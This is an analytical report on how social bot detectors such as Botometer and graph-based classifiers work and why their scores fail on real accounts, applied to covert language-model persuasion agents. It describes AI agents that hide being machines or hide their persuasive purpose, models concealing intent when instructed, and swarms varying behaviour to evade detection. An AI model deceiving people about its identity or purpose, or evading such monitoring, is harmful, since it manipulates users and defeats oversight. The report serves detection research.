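# What the record of social bot detection implies for detecting covert language-model persuasion agents

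## What bot detectors look for and what a covert persuasion agent is

Social bot detection means finding social media accounts run wholly or partly by software. Research on it began in about 2010 and has mostly dealt with Twitter (now X), which for years let outside programs post and researchers collect data through its programming interface. The early cases were crude. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) describes a small network of automated accounts that smeared a candidate in a 2010 special election in Massachusetts, and a Russian campaign about a year later in which bots clogged the hashtags that activists were using to discuss an election. After 2016, when platforms came under public pressure over organised disinformation, the search widened to fake accounts of every kind, including those run by hand.

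Language models now let operators (the people or organisations behind such accounts) run programs that argue with one stranger at a time, at length and in good prose, which older bots could not do. How far the lessons of bot detection apply to these programs depends on what each method was detecting, and working that out requires distinguishing the kinds of account.

### Bots, trolls and the accounts in between

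*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a social bot as a social media account that is totally or partially automated, whatever its purpose. Some social bots inflate the follower counts of public figures or promote a stock. Others do useful work, and *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2024) lists sharing news and disaster information among the examples. The word "bot" on its own is broader. As Gorwa and Guilbeault point out, the often-repeated estimate that bots produce more than half of all web traffic refers to crawlers and similar programs, which index or copy web pages and do not communicate with users of social platforms.

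A person can also run a fake account manually. Gorwa and Guilbeault propose the term sock puppet for a false identity controlled this way. Politically motivated sock puppets are usually called trolls, especially when a government or its proxies coordinate them. The best-known employer of trolls is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that reportedly housed hundreds of bloggers outside St Petersburg and paid them to post pro-Russian material under fabricated profiles. Journalists often called these accounts "Russian bots" even though people ran them. Sock puppets and deceptive bots both need a persona, meaning the invented name, biography, photograph and voice that the account presents.

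A partly automated account, or cyborg, falls between a bot and a sock puppet. One definition, from 2010, is a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot". Nobody has settled how much automation makes an account a cyborg. The term might cover a person who schedules posts a day ahead, or a broadcaster whose account posts headlines automatically while an editor checks it occasionally.

A detector's measured error can depend on whether cyborgs count as bots. Suppose its designers count any partly automated account as a bot, while its testers label cyborgs as human because a person sometimes answers messages. Every cyborg the detector flags then counts as a false alarm, even though the detector did what its designers intended. Cresci and colleagues consider such a test unfair and recommend a continuous score for the degree of automation instead of a yes-or-no label.

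### The covert persuasion agent

A covert persuasion agent is a language-model system that talks to people to change their views or choices while hiding that it is a machine, who it acts for, or what its goal is. Hiding any one of these is enough. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) similarly defines covert deployments of language models as those that interact with users without reliably disclosing automation or intent. Its case was a set of undisclosed AI accounts that debated users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView.

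It would be natural to assume that hiding the machine is the concealment that matters most. An experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, suggests otherwise, at least for direct conversations with a chatbot. They had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talk for two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and measured each person's support for the policy before and after on a 100-point scale. The chatbot was the same for everyone and only the disclosure varied:

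- With no disclosure, support rose by 12.6 points.
- With a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, it rose by 13.1 points.
- With the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the stance it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal, it rose by 6.3 points.

The label alone made no meaningful difference, but knowing the purpose cut the effect roughly in half. Between 98 and 99 percent of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked with an AI, so the label gave them little new information. The experiment therefore cannot show what happens on a forum where readers mistake the agent for a person. It does show that a system can disclose that it is a machine and still withhold its purpose, which would have reduced its effect on listeners.

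Current law mostly addresses whether users know they are dealing with AI, rather than whether they know it is trying to persuade them. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. A campaign could meet that duty without disclosing its purpose. In an experiment on shopping assistants, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that leading models could effectively conceal persuasive intent when instructed to.

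### Three questions about an account

A detector can try to determine whether an account is automated, whether it is coordinated with others, or whether it deceptively pursues a goal. Public debate and some of the research tend to conflate these three questions.

Knowing that an account is automated tells us little about its purpose, since the same kind of program can serve an activist or a foreign government. Gorwa and Guilbeault give the example of ImpostorBuster, a bot built to combat antisemitism on Twitter. Twitter removed it, apparently through an automatic process that looked at features such as how often it posted, but left up hateful accounts that the bot had been built to oppose. If this explanation is right, the process correctly detected automation but didn't help determine the bot's purpose, which was what mattered.

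Coordination concerns how accounts relate to each other. The term became common after 2018, when Facebook introduced the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. A year later the company added that fake accounts must be central to the operation. Both definitions appear in a survey by Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*.

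Researchers usually measure something narrower. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) defines coordination as an "unexpected, suspicious, or exceptional similarity" between users, which in practice may mean that two accounts repeatedly retweet the same posts. Users can show this similarity without having agreed to act together or even knowing each other, as a singer's fans can when they spontaneously support their idol. The accounts need not be automated either, and the paper cites earlier findings of little or no correlation between coordinated and automated accounts. It also notes that an ill-intentioned person with a single fake account is inauthentic but coordinates with nobody.

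An account has a deceptive goal, in the sense used here, if it misleads people about who is speaking, for whom, or to what end, and does so to get something from them. This excludes a campaigner who openly asks for votes and so deceives nobody about wanting them. It also excludes a dissident who posts under a false name to escape the police but is frank about the cause.

Some cases are hard to classify even with this definition. In June 2020 many teenagers used TikTok to organise mass reservations for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not mean to attend. They misled the rally's organisers, but Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against the scheme as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because it used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook users.

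The table applies the three questions to five invented accounts. The troll works in an office with other trolls, and the campaigner writes on her own behalf.

| Account | Automated? | Coordinated with others? | Deceptively pursuing a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather bot, openly labelled as a bot | Yes | No | No |
| Paid human troll | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fan who posts in step with other fans | No | Yes, by the similarity measure | No |
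| Sincere campaigner who polishes her posts with a chatbot | No; software edits the text, but she runs the account | No | No |
| Language-model persona run for a client | Yes | Only if the operator runs other accounts alongside it | Yes |

A perfect detector of automation would flag the weather bot and the persona but clear the troll. A perfect detector of coordination would flag the fan and might clear the persona. A program that recognises machine-written text would probably have trouble distinguishing the persona from the campaigner, since a language model helped write the text of both. Only the last column separates the troll and the persona from the three innocent accounts.

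A platform's data offer the least direct evidence for the last column. Mannocci and colleagues divide coordinated behaviour into actors, actions and intent. Actors can misrepresent themselves and conceal their intent, but their actions are typically visible. Most detection methods therefore start from the actions, and observers have to infer the intent.

### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each account a score, and whoever uses the detector picks a threshold above which an account counts as flagged. Four quantities then describe the result. They apply to any of the three questions, although "bot" is the usual target:

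- Recall is the share of the accounts sought that the detector catches.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it wrongly flags.
- The base rate is the share of all accounts examined that really are of the kind sought.
- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are of the kind sought.

A lower threshold catches more bots and also flags more innocent people, so recall and the false positive rate rise together. Precision follows from the other three quantities:

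precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the fraction of examined accounts that are bots, and multiplying it by recall gives the fraction that are correctly flagged. The remaining accounts, a fraction of 1 minus the base rate, are not bots, and multiplying that fraction by the false positive rate gives the fraction that are wrongly flagged. Precision is the correctly flagged fraction divided by the sum of both flagged fractions.

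When bots are rare, nearly every account is genuine, so even a small false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than there are bots to catch. A detector's flags can therefore be mostly right on a test set that is half bots and mostly wrong on a platform with few bots, even if its recall and false positive rate are the same on both. This reasoning applies to any rare target. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) applies the formula to detecting hidden intentions in language-model output and shows that precision falls sharply there too as the target becomes rarer.

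Many studies report a different number, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it does not depend on the base rate. A detector with a high AUC can therefore have low precision, and readers cannot tell whether it does from the AUC alone.

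All of these measures except the base rate require ground truth, the labels that researchers take as correct when they train or test a detector, and estimating the base rate from data requires it too. Bot labels often come from people who look at accounts and decide, and Gorwa and Guilbeault note that people are not particularly good at this. Cresci and colleagues add that bots come in botnets, groups of accounts under one controller that tend to share peculiarities, and that nobody knows how many botnets remain undiscovered or what they look like. Researchers therefore cannot draw a random sample of all bots, and a published recall figure covers only the sorts of bot that someone had already found. Labels for deceptive goals are even harder to obtain, because the labeller has to identify an intention that the operator has good reason to hide.

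### Why the old record matters and where it may not apply

The record of bot detection is relevant to covert persuasion agents because these agents can work on the same platforms and for many of the same operators, and because investigators again lack trustworthy ground truth. The analogy may fail because a persuasion agent can work alone, write well and converse. In 2018, Gorwa and Guilbeault described most social bots as following fixed scripts to post predetermined messages or copy other users, and as unable to take part in a conversation.

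Each of these differences removes something that a detector might have used. If an agent works alone, there is no second account to compare it with. If an operator runs many agents, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect them to keep persistent identities and memories, vary their tone and posting rhythm, and adjust to the replies they receive (*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, 2025). That would weaken methods that look for accounts behaving suspiciously alike. Their argument is largely a projection, and they label it as conditional.

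A later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious about timing. It describes four levels of increasing autonomy. At the first, people use a model to write or translate their posts. At the second, people still largely direct networks of synthetic personas. At the third, groups of agents adapt their messages and targets with less supervision, and at the fourth, swarms revise their own intermediate objectives. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of humans and models to come first.

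If that is right, the first agents that detectors encounter will often be cyborgs, in which a person chooses the targets or supplies an established account and a model does much of the writing. Researchers agree least on how to label these accounts. According to Gorwa and Guilbeault, the best academic detectors of 2018 could not identify them accurately, because any human engagement threw off models that relied on account features.

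## How account classifiers such as Botometer work

Most of the detectors that outside researchers built for Twitter classify one account at a time from its public data. The best known is Botometer, which a group at Indiana University opened to the public in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. It was used about 18,000 times in its first eight months and had received more than a million queries by early 2016 (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016, *BotOrNot*). By 2022 it was handling around a quarter of a million queries a day and had answered over half a billion (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022, *Botometer 101*). Many published findings about bots therefore depend on how Botometer computed its scores.

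### From a Twitter handle to a score

Suppose a journalist wanted to check an account that retweeted one politician all day, and typed its handle into the 2020 version of Botometer. The program first requested the account's 200 most recent tweets from Twitter's programming interface, along with recent tweets by other people that mentioned it. From this material and the profile it computed more than 1,000 features, which are numbers that each describe one aspect of the account. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, list 1,150 of them in six classes, which later versions kept:

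| Class | Examples of what the features measure |
|---|---|
| Profile | Length of the screen name, number of digits in it, default picture, age of the account |
| Friends | Age and popularity of the accounts that it retweets or mentions, and of those that retweet or mention it |
| Network | How densely retweets and mentions connect the users around it |
| Timing | Gaps between consecutive tweets, retweets and mentions |
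| Content | Words per tweet, share of verbs and adjectives, variety of vocabulary |
| Sentiment | Happiness of the words used, number of emoticons |

The total is so high because the program summarised many of these measurements with eight statistics. For the gaps between tweets, these include the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. A script that posts every ten minutes would have a standard deviation near zero. None of the features measures what a tweet argues or whether it is true.

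The program then passed the numbers to a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the account is less than 90 days old, that ends in a vote for "bot" or "human". Training builds each tree from a different random sample of labelled accounts, so the trees give different answers on difficult cases. Varol and colleagues used 100 trees, so if 70 voted "bot", the account's raw score was 0.7.

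Botometer's first training set contained about 15,000 bots and 16,000 humans. An earlier team had caught the bots with honeypots, accounts that posted meaningless messages on the assumption that only other bots would follow them. A high score therefore meant that an account resembled bots that researchers had already caught.

### Why a score of 0.7 is not a 70 percent chance

Many early users misread a score of 0.3 as a 30 percent chance that the account was a bot, or as a sign that the account was 30 percent automated. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) report in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* that both misreadings persisted even though the website explained the score.

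An account's raw score is the share of trees that vote "bot", not the share of accounts with that score that are bots. Most raw scores fell near the middle of the scale, where a small difference in score could mean a large difference in the proportion of bots. When Pew Research Center checked the scores against 206 accounts that a third party had coded, a threshold near 0.43, rather than 0.5, classified them most accurately.

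In version 3, released in May 2018, Botometer's developers tried to correct the misreadings. They fitted a curve that translated each raw score into the proportion of bots among training accounts with similar scores. This calibration kept the accounts in the same order, so the AUC did not change. The website also began to show scores from 0 to 5, which look less like percentages.

A calibrated score still reflected a training set that was roughly half bots. Version 3 therefore added a second number, the Complete Automation Probability, which takes account of the base rate through Bayes' theorem:

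P(bot | S) = P(S | bot) × P(bot) / [P(S | bot) × P(bot) + P(S | human) × (1 − P(bot))]

Here S is the score, P(bot) is the base rate of bots, and P(S | bot) is how often bots receive that score. Suppose bots receive a particular score four times as often as humans do. In a sample that is half bots, an account with this score has an 80 percent chance of being a bot. If only 15 percent of accounts are bots, the chance falls to about 41 percent.

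To correct its scores for how common bots are, Botometer assumed a base rate of 15 percent for every account. That figure is the upper end of an estimate by Varol and colleagues, who ran an earlier version of the same classifier on active English-language accounts and concluded that 9 to 15 percent were bots. Any errors in the classifier's count therefore carried over into the correction. Botometer also used the same rate for a random sample of users and for a list of accounts already under suspicion, where the true rate would be higher.

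Even specialists can confuse these quantities. In an example from their 2022 tutorial, Yang and colleagues say that 90 percent of accounts with a raw score above 0.96 are bots, and they call the other 10 percent a false positive rate. In the terms defined earlier, the 90 percent is the precision. With a base rate of 15 percent, the false positive rate would be below 2 percent.

In a 2018 survey of 731 visitors to the website, more than 80 percent said the scores were easy to understand. The respondents were self-selected, and the survey did not test whether they understood the scores. Yang and colleagues now advise researchers to compare the whole distribution of scores in two groups of accounts, or at least to repeat the analysis with several thresholds, because no single threshold sorts cyborgs neatly into bots and humans.

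### From one forest to an ensemble

Botometer went through four main versions:

| Version | Released | Main change | Published AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 1,150 features, trained on honeypot bots | 0.95 |
| 2 | May 2016 | Added newer accounts labelled by hand | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| 3 | May 2018 | 1,209 features; added spam bots, purchased followers and other collections | 0.97 |
| 4 | 2020 | Separate classifiers for different types of bot | 0.99 |

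All these figures come from cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train on part of their labelled data and test on the rest. The test accounts therefore come from the same collections as the training accounts. The collections changed between versions, so the rise from 0.95 to 0.99 does not measure progress on a fixed task. Davis and colleagues warned that 0.95 probably overstated performance because the training data were old. When Varol and colleagues tested a model trained only on honeypot bots against newer accounts, its AUC was 0.85. They reached 0.90 to 0.94 by training and testing on mixtures of the old and new accounts.

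Version 3 also added features aimed at organised influence operations. One feature could identify an account whose profile gave US Eastern time while most of its followers were on Moscow time. Another compared an account's recent posting rate with its lifetime total, since a large mismatch suggests that the operator deletes posts in bulk.

Adding data in this way helped with the kinds of bot that someone had labelled. To examine why a classifier missed other kinds, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, trained random forests on one collection of accounts and tested them on another. Humans usually received low bot scores whichever collection they came from, but unfamiliar kinds of bot often did not receive high ones.

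The proposed explanation is that people behave fairly similarly across datasets, while each type of bot has its own distinguishing features. For traditional spam bots, the most informative feature was how much their use of adjectives varied. For fake followers, it was an extreme ratio between the number of accounts they followed and the number of followers they had. A single random forest trained on every type mostly learns the features that identify the largest groups. If a bot shows only the features of a small group, the trees that recognize it can be outvoted.

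Version 4 kept the earlier kind of random forest, trained on all the human and bot accounts in the training data, and added one forest for each bot type. The public version had six types: fake followers, spammers, self-declared bots, political "astroturf" accounts that imitate grassroots support, financial bots, and others. Each specialised forest was trained on bots of its own type and an equal number of human accounts.

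To combine the forests, the program compared the general forest's confidence that the account was human (1 minus its bot score) with each specialised forest's bot score. It then used the bot score from the forest with the highest of these values. Suppose the general forest gave an account a bot score of 0.35, which means 0.65 confidence that it was human. Version 3 would probably have classified the account as human. If the fake-follower forest gave it 0.9, the account received a high bot score because 0.9 exceeds 0.65. If no specialised forest exceeded 0.65, the program used the general forest's low score.

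A new bot thus needed to resemble only one known type closely. The test was whether this helped on collections left out of training. The table gives the results in percent, including F1, a combined measure (the harmonic mean) of precision and recall that is high only when both are:

| Test | Classifier | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over six collections | Version 3 | 42 | 52 | 47 |
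| | Ensemble | 84 | 64 | 73 |
| Collections pooled | Version 3 | 77 | 70 | 73 |
| | Ensemble | 86 | 70 | 77 |

The improvement looks large in the average and modest in the pooled test. The average gives every collection equal weight, including one with only 27 bots, and two of the six contained bots used to train the ensemble. (With those bots removed from training, its F1 was still 84 and 80 percent on the two.) The pooled test instead gives most of the weight to a single collection of accounts that tweeted about stocks, which supplied about three quarters of its bots. Both tests support the claim that the ensemble found more unfamiliar bots, but the size of the gain depends heavily on which bots it is tested on.

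The pooled test contained 9,432 bots and 8,862 humans. With that mix, 86 percent recall and 70 percent precision imply that the ensemble wrongly flagged nearly four in ten humans.

The ensemble did no better than its predecessor on familiar kinds of account, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.97. The developers inspected 50 accounts that were labelled human but on which the two classifiers disagreed. Most of these accounts came from the old honeypot collection, and most of the 50 labels were out of date. After dropping that collection and rearranging the training data, the developers published an AUC of 0.99 for version 4.

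The ensemble was also easier to update. When a new type of bot appeared, the developers could train one more forest and leave the others unchanged. In their experiment, this took fewer labelled examples than retraining version 3, because new examples had little influence among the 67,000 already in its training set.

### Graph neural networks and the TwiBot benchmarks

The main academic alternatives to Botometer are graph neural networks, which treat accounts as points and the relations between them as links. The network combines numbers describing an account's profile and text with those of the accounts linked to it, then classifies the account from the result. BotRGCN, a system from 2021, handles different types of link separately. An operator can easily rewrite a profile but has less control over who follows it, so an account's links might reveal a bot that looks normal by itself. These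 networks still classify each account individually, unlike methods that search for groups acting together.

Graph methods need data on who follows whom, which most older collections lacked. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *TwiBot-20*, started from 40 prominent accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, collected their followers and the accounts they followed, and repeated the process from those accounts. The collection covers 229,573 users, 11,826 of them labelled. Five paid annotators examined each account to be labelled, and the team resolved most disagreements by messaging the users or inspecting the accounts itself. The best method in the original test, a random forest using profile data, classified 81.9 percent of accounts correctly. Botometer classified 55.8 percent correctly, compared with 96 percent on a collection from 2017.

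Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *TwiBot-22*, built a larger benchmark of one million accounts and ran 35 detection methods on it and on older collections. On TwiBot-20, the best accuracy rose to 86.9 percent, achieved by a graph method. On TwiBot-22, BotRGCN had the highest accuracy, at 79.7 percent with an F1 of 57.5, while Botometer had an accuracy of 49.9 percent and an F1 of 42.8. The comparison put Botometer at a disadvantage because the team used it as a finished service, while the other methods could train on accounts from the benchmark.

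Accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the accounts are labeled "human". A method called NameBot, which looks only at usernames, found almost no bots (its F1 was 0.5 out of 100) but still had an accuracy of 70.6 percent. A 2017 method that uses no graph had an F1 of 58.7, narrowly beating BotRGCN. The links clearly helped BotRGCN, though, because its F1 dropped to 41.2 when the team removed the graph component.

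The labels in TwiBot-22 are also partly machine-generated. Experts labelled 1,000 accounts, and the team then used hand-written rules and seven trained models to label the rest. Three of those models were graph neural networks, so the labels may have favoured similar methods in the test. BotRGCN, itself a graph neural network, still had the best F1 of the six methods tested against the expert labels alone. It found 56 percent of the bots, and 80 percent of the accounts it flagged were bots.

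Newer systems have higher reported scores. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) names BotBR, from 2025, as the state of the art on TwiBot-22. In *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025), a method based on small recurring patterns of links scored 0.942 on the same dataset, compared with 0.896 for BotRGCN. These scores are not comparable with the accuracies above.

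### Dependence on the platform's data

All these methods work only with data that the platform releases. Facebook has been unwilling to share data on individual accounts, and even Twitter limited access. Its interface allowed version 4 of Botometer to check at most 43,200 accounts a day per access key. The developers therefore offered BotometerLite, which used only the profile data attached to every tweet and could check about 8.6 million accounts a day, though less accurately.

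Twitter could also make a feature unusable by changing its interface. In 2019, for privacy reasons, it stopped revealing whether users had enabled location sharing, which had been an important signal. It also withdrew the time-zone and language data that version 3 had started using to detect influence operations. By 2020 the number of usable features had fallen from 1,209 to 1,160.

The largest loss came in 2023, when Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, ended free access to the interface. Yang and colleagues report that many research projects were cancelled or suspended. Botometer could no longer fetch and score accounts on request. Its successor, Botometer X, serves scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to the notes for the *Botometer X Python API*, published by OSoMe, the Indiana University observatory that runs the service. The university's catalogue entry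 for the *Botometer Pro Api* adds that it can calculate new scores if users supply the data.

The change also made old studies harder to repeat. Twitter's terms had let academics share lists of tweet and user identifiers, which colleagues could use to download the data again. Assenmacher, Sen and colleagues, in *The End of the Rehydration Era*, describe how the platform's changes disrupted this practice, including for bot detection.

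The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms, including X, to give researchers access to data. In January 2024, Yang and colleagues called this a potential remedy but were unsure whether researchers would get the data they needed. Researchers who do get new data can submit it to Botometer X, although the training datasets published for version 4 date from 2020 or earlier.

Some researchers still rely on data from before ChatGPT's release. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (2026) tested its detector on 30,000 accounts from TwiBot-22 and used BotRGCN's 2022 results as a reference point. Feng and colleagues collected that benchmark's data between January and March 2022, months before the release, so it provides little evidence about accounts run by current language models.

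## Why high test scores did not carry over to real accounts

Developers tested most of these detectors on accounts from the same collections as the training data. A detector could score well on such a test by learning how bots differ from people, or by learning how one team gathered its bots and another gathered its humans. Researchers who examined this between 2020 and 2023 found that the second explanation accounted for much of the apparent success.

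### One question that separated bots from people

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined 11 widely used collections of labelled Twitter accounts. They had originally set out to study harmful information and needed to remove the bots first. An off-the-shelf model immediately classified the accounts in one collection with 99 percent accuracy. Schutzman told Walsh, in *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems*, that the team assumed it had made a mistake.

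To find out what a detector was picking up on, researchers trained decision trees limited to four yes-or-no questions in a row. One of the most famous datasets, released in 2017, contains 3,474 humans and 10,894 bots, so calling every account a bot would be right 76 percent of the time. Checking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" was right 98 percent of the time, about two points below the best neural network.

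The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who mentioned earthquakes and asked them for more information. Anyone who answered sensibly was evidently a person, so the researchers could reuse these accounts as verified humans. These accounts had used the word "earthquake" because of how they were collected, so the word is useless for finding bots anywhere else.

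Other collections had similar flaws. On TwiBot-20, checking only whether an account had Twitter's verification badge gave 82 percent accuracy, matching the best result in the benchmark's original test. The benchmark's creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human. On Botometer's old honeypot collection, two questions gave 91 percent accuracy, and an important one was when the account was created. The honeypots ran for about eight months from December 2009, and few of the spam accounts they caught were more than a month old when collection began, probably because Twitter suspended such accounts quickly.

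Ten of the 11 collections had a published best result, and the shallow trees came within five percentage points of its accuracy on seven of them. The largest gap, 22 points, was on bots that researchers had picked out for suspicious retweet timing, and the team did not have the timing data.

Hays and colleagues tested whether a rule learned on one collection would work on another, as it should if bots were this easy to recognise. They trained random forests on each collection and tested them on the others, where most did no better than guessing. They then trained on all the collections but one and tested on the one left out. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

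| Collection left out | Accounts from the training collections | Accounts from the collection left out |
|---|---|---|
| gilani-2017 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| twibot-2020 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| feedback-2019 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| stock-2018 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| caverlee-2011 (honeypots) | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| yang-2013 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| midterm-2018 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| cresci-2015 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
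| cresci-2017 ("earthquake") | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The collections in the last three rows share accounts with others in the training data or came from teams using similar methods, so their high scores are not clear successes. For each of the other seven, training on the nine remaining collections barely helped.

These forests were simpler than Botometer. In the tests that paired one collection with another, they used only an account's numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists, though adding the other features a pair shared made little difference. Botometer's 2020 ensemble did better on its own pooled test, where its recall and precision work out to a balanced accuracy of about 0.73, which is better than guessing but far below what readers would expect from an AUC of 0.99.

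The ensemble's specialised forests could help detect new spam bots only if those bots resembled known ones. Hays and colleagues found that a shallow decision tree could identify which of seven collections a spam bot came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with roughly 0.14 for guessing. The bots in one collection, for instance, tweeted mostly in Italian. Spam bots from different sources therefore differed from each other about as plainly as they differed from people. The team doubts that more collections gathered in the same way would help much.

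### How rare bots turn small errors into wrong flags

Precision falls as bots become rarer, even if a detector's error rates carry over perfectly. Take a detector with a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent, and run it on 10,000 accounts:

| Bots among 10,000 accounts | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10 percent) | 900 | 450 | 67 percent |
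| 100 (1 percent) | 90 | 495 | 15 percent |

At a base rate of 1 percent, more than five of every six flags are wrong.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, measured how much this mattered for version 3 of Botometer. They chose accounts that left little doubt about whether they were human or bot: 502 members of the US Congress, 516 German members of parliament, 928 mostly self-declared bots and 27 German-language bots. They added 2,161 accounts labelled by Botometer's own developers, bringing the total to 4,134, and requested a score for every account daily from March to June 2019.

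The AUC was 0.85 for all accounts together. With the same, largely English-language bots, it was 0.93 when the humans were American politicians and about 0.77 when they were German politicians. To see what this meant in practice, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled the accounts so that 15 percent were bots and applied thresholds from published studies. The false positive rates below follow from their precision and recall figures.

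| Accounts and threshold | Precision | Bots missed | Humans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts, score above 0.76 | 59 percent | 80 percent | about 2.5 percent |
| German politicians and bots, score above 0.76 | 24 percent | 90 percent | about 6 percent |
| All accounts, Complete Automation Probability above 0.25 | 55 percent | 71 percent | about 4 percent |
| German politicians and bots, Complete Automation Probability above 0.25 | 30 percent | 82 percent | about 7 percent |

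Although the false positive rate was only 2.5 percent, 41 percent of the flagged accounts were people. The strict threshold of 0.76 was meant to prevent this, but its main effect was that the detector missed most of the bots.

Scores also changed over time. Over the three months, 27 percent of the self-declared bots were above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another, as were 7 percent of the German politicians and 0.6 percent of the American ones. A study that collected scores in a single week could therefore identify different accounts as bots than one run a month later. Botometer's developers suggested that some of the politicians had partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians with scores above 0.76 and found one whose Facebook posts went automatically to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive.

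They also advise against comparing whole distributions of scores, a method Botometer's developers recommend, because the distributions differed between groups of humans in their data. A group could therefore seem more bot-like without containing more bots.

### Checking flagged accounts by hand

Clear-cut accounts, such as those of members of Congress, can be labeled reliably, but people don't need a bot detector to classify them. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, instead inspected accounts that Botometer had flagged in two published studies.

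The first study reported that 9.9 percent of the Twitter followers of seven German parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil were not given the raw data, so they repeated the procedure in May 2019 with the same Botometer threshold of 0.76. This time Botometer flagged 270,572 of 521,991 followers, or 52 percent. A version with recalibrated scores had been released in the meantime, which may explain part of the increase. Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th, read the tweets and interactions of the resulting 109 accounts, and judged none of them to be a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted exactly once, including a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account.

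The second study had counted 197,971 bots among about five million accounts that tweeted about vaccines, and its authors shared their list. This was a fairer test because it covered only accounts that had tweeted about the subject, which excluded most inactive ones. Of 121 flagged accounts that still existed, 116 showed no sign of automation. They included a trauma surgeon, a former director at the World Health Organization and at least two people who had retweeted a plea for a blood donor for a sick dog, which contained the word "vaccinations". The other five used some automation for harmless purposes, such as posting research jobs in the Netherlands.

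Gallwitz and Kreil report that two other teams got similar results when they checked Botometer's output by hand. In a study of tweets about masks, researchers examined 500 random accounts and found no bots, while Botometer had flagged 29. In a study of opinions on vaccines, one of 68 accounts with high scores turned out to be automated.

These checks are good evidence that most flags in these studies were wrong, but weaker evidence for Gallwitz and Kreil's conclusion that the best estimate of social bots among the German parties' followers is zero. Finding no bots in 109 accounts is compatible with a true share of up to about 3 percent, which would mean more than 7,000 bots among the flagged accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil also examined no accounts with low scores, although they had earlier found that Botometer scored 61 percent of one set of known bots as human. In the vaccine sample, 11 accounts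 had been deleted before anyone could look at them, but even if all 11 had been bots, only 16 of 132 flags, or 12 percent, would have been correct.

### Disagreement between tools and between people

Using a different tool does not solve the problem. Hays and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Martini and others applied three public detection tools to five political debates and found that the tools disagreed significantly about which accounts were bots. When two tools disagree about an account, at least one is wrong, and a researcher without trustworthy labels cannot tell which.

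The labels used to train and test bot detectors mostly come from people. Beatson, Gibson and colleagues argue in *Automation on Twitter* that ordinary users cannot judge with certainty which accounts are bots. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that annotators systematically tend to label accounts as bots when they disagree with the opinions those accounts express. That evidence includes a 2021 experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues, *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!* If annotators with this bias label a training set, the classifier can learn to treat one side's ordinary supporters as bots, and a test that uses the same annotators' labels would count those errors as correct.

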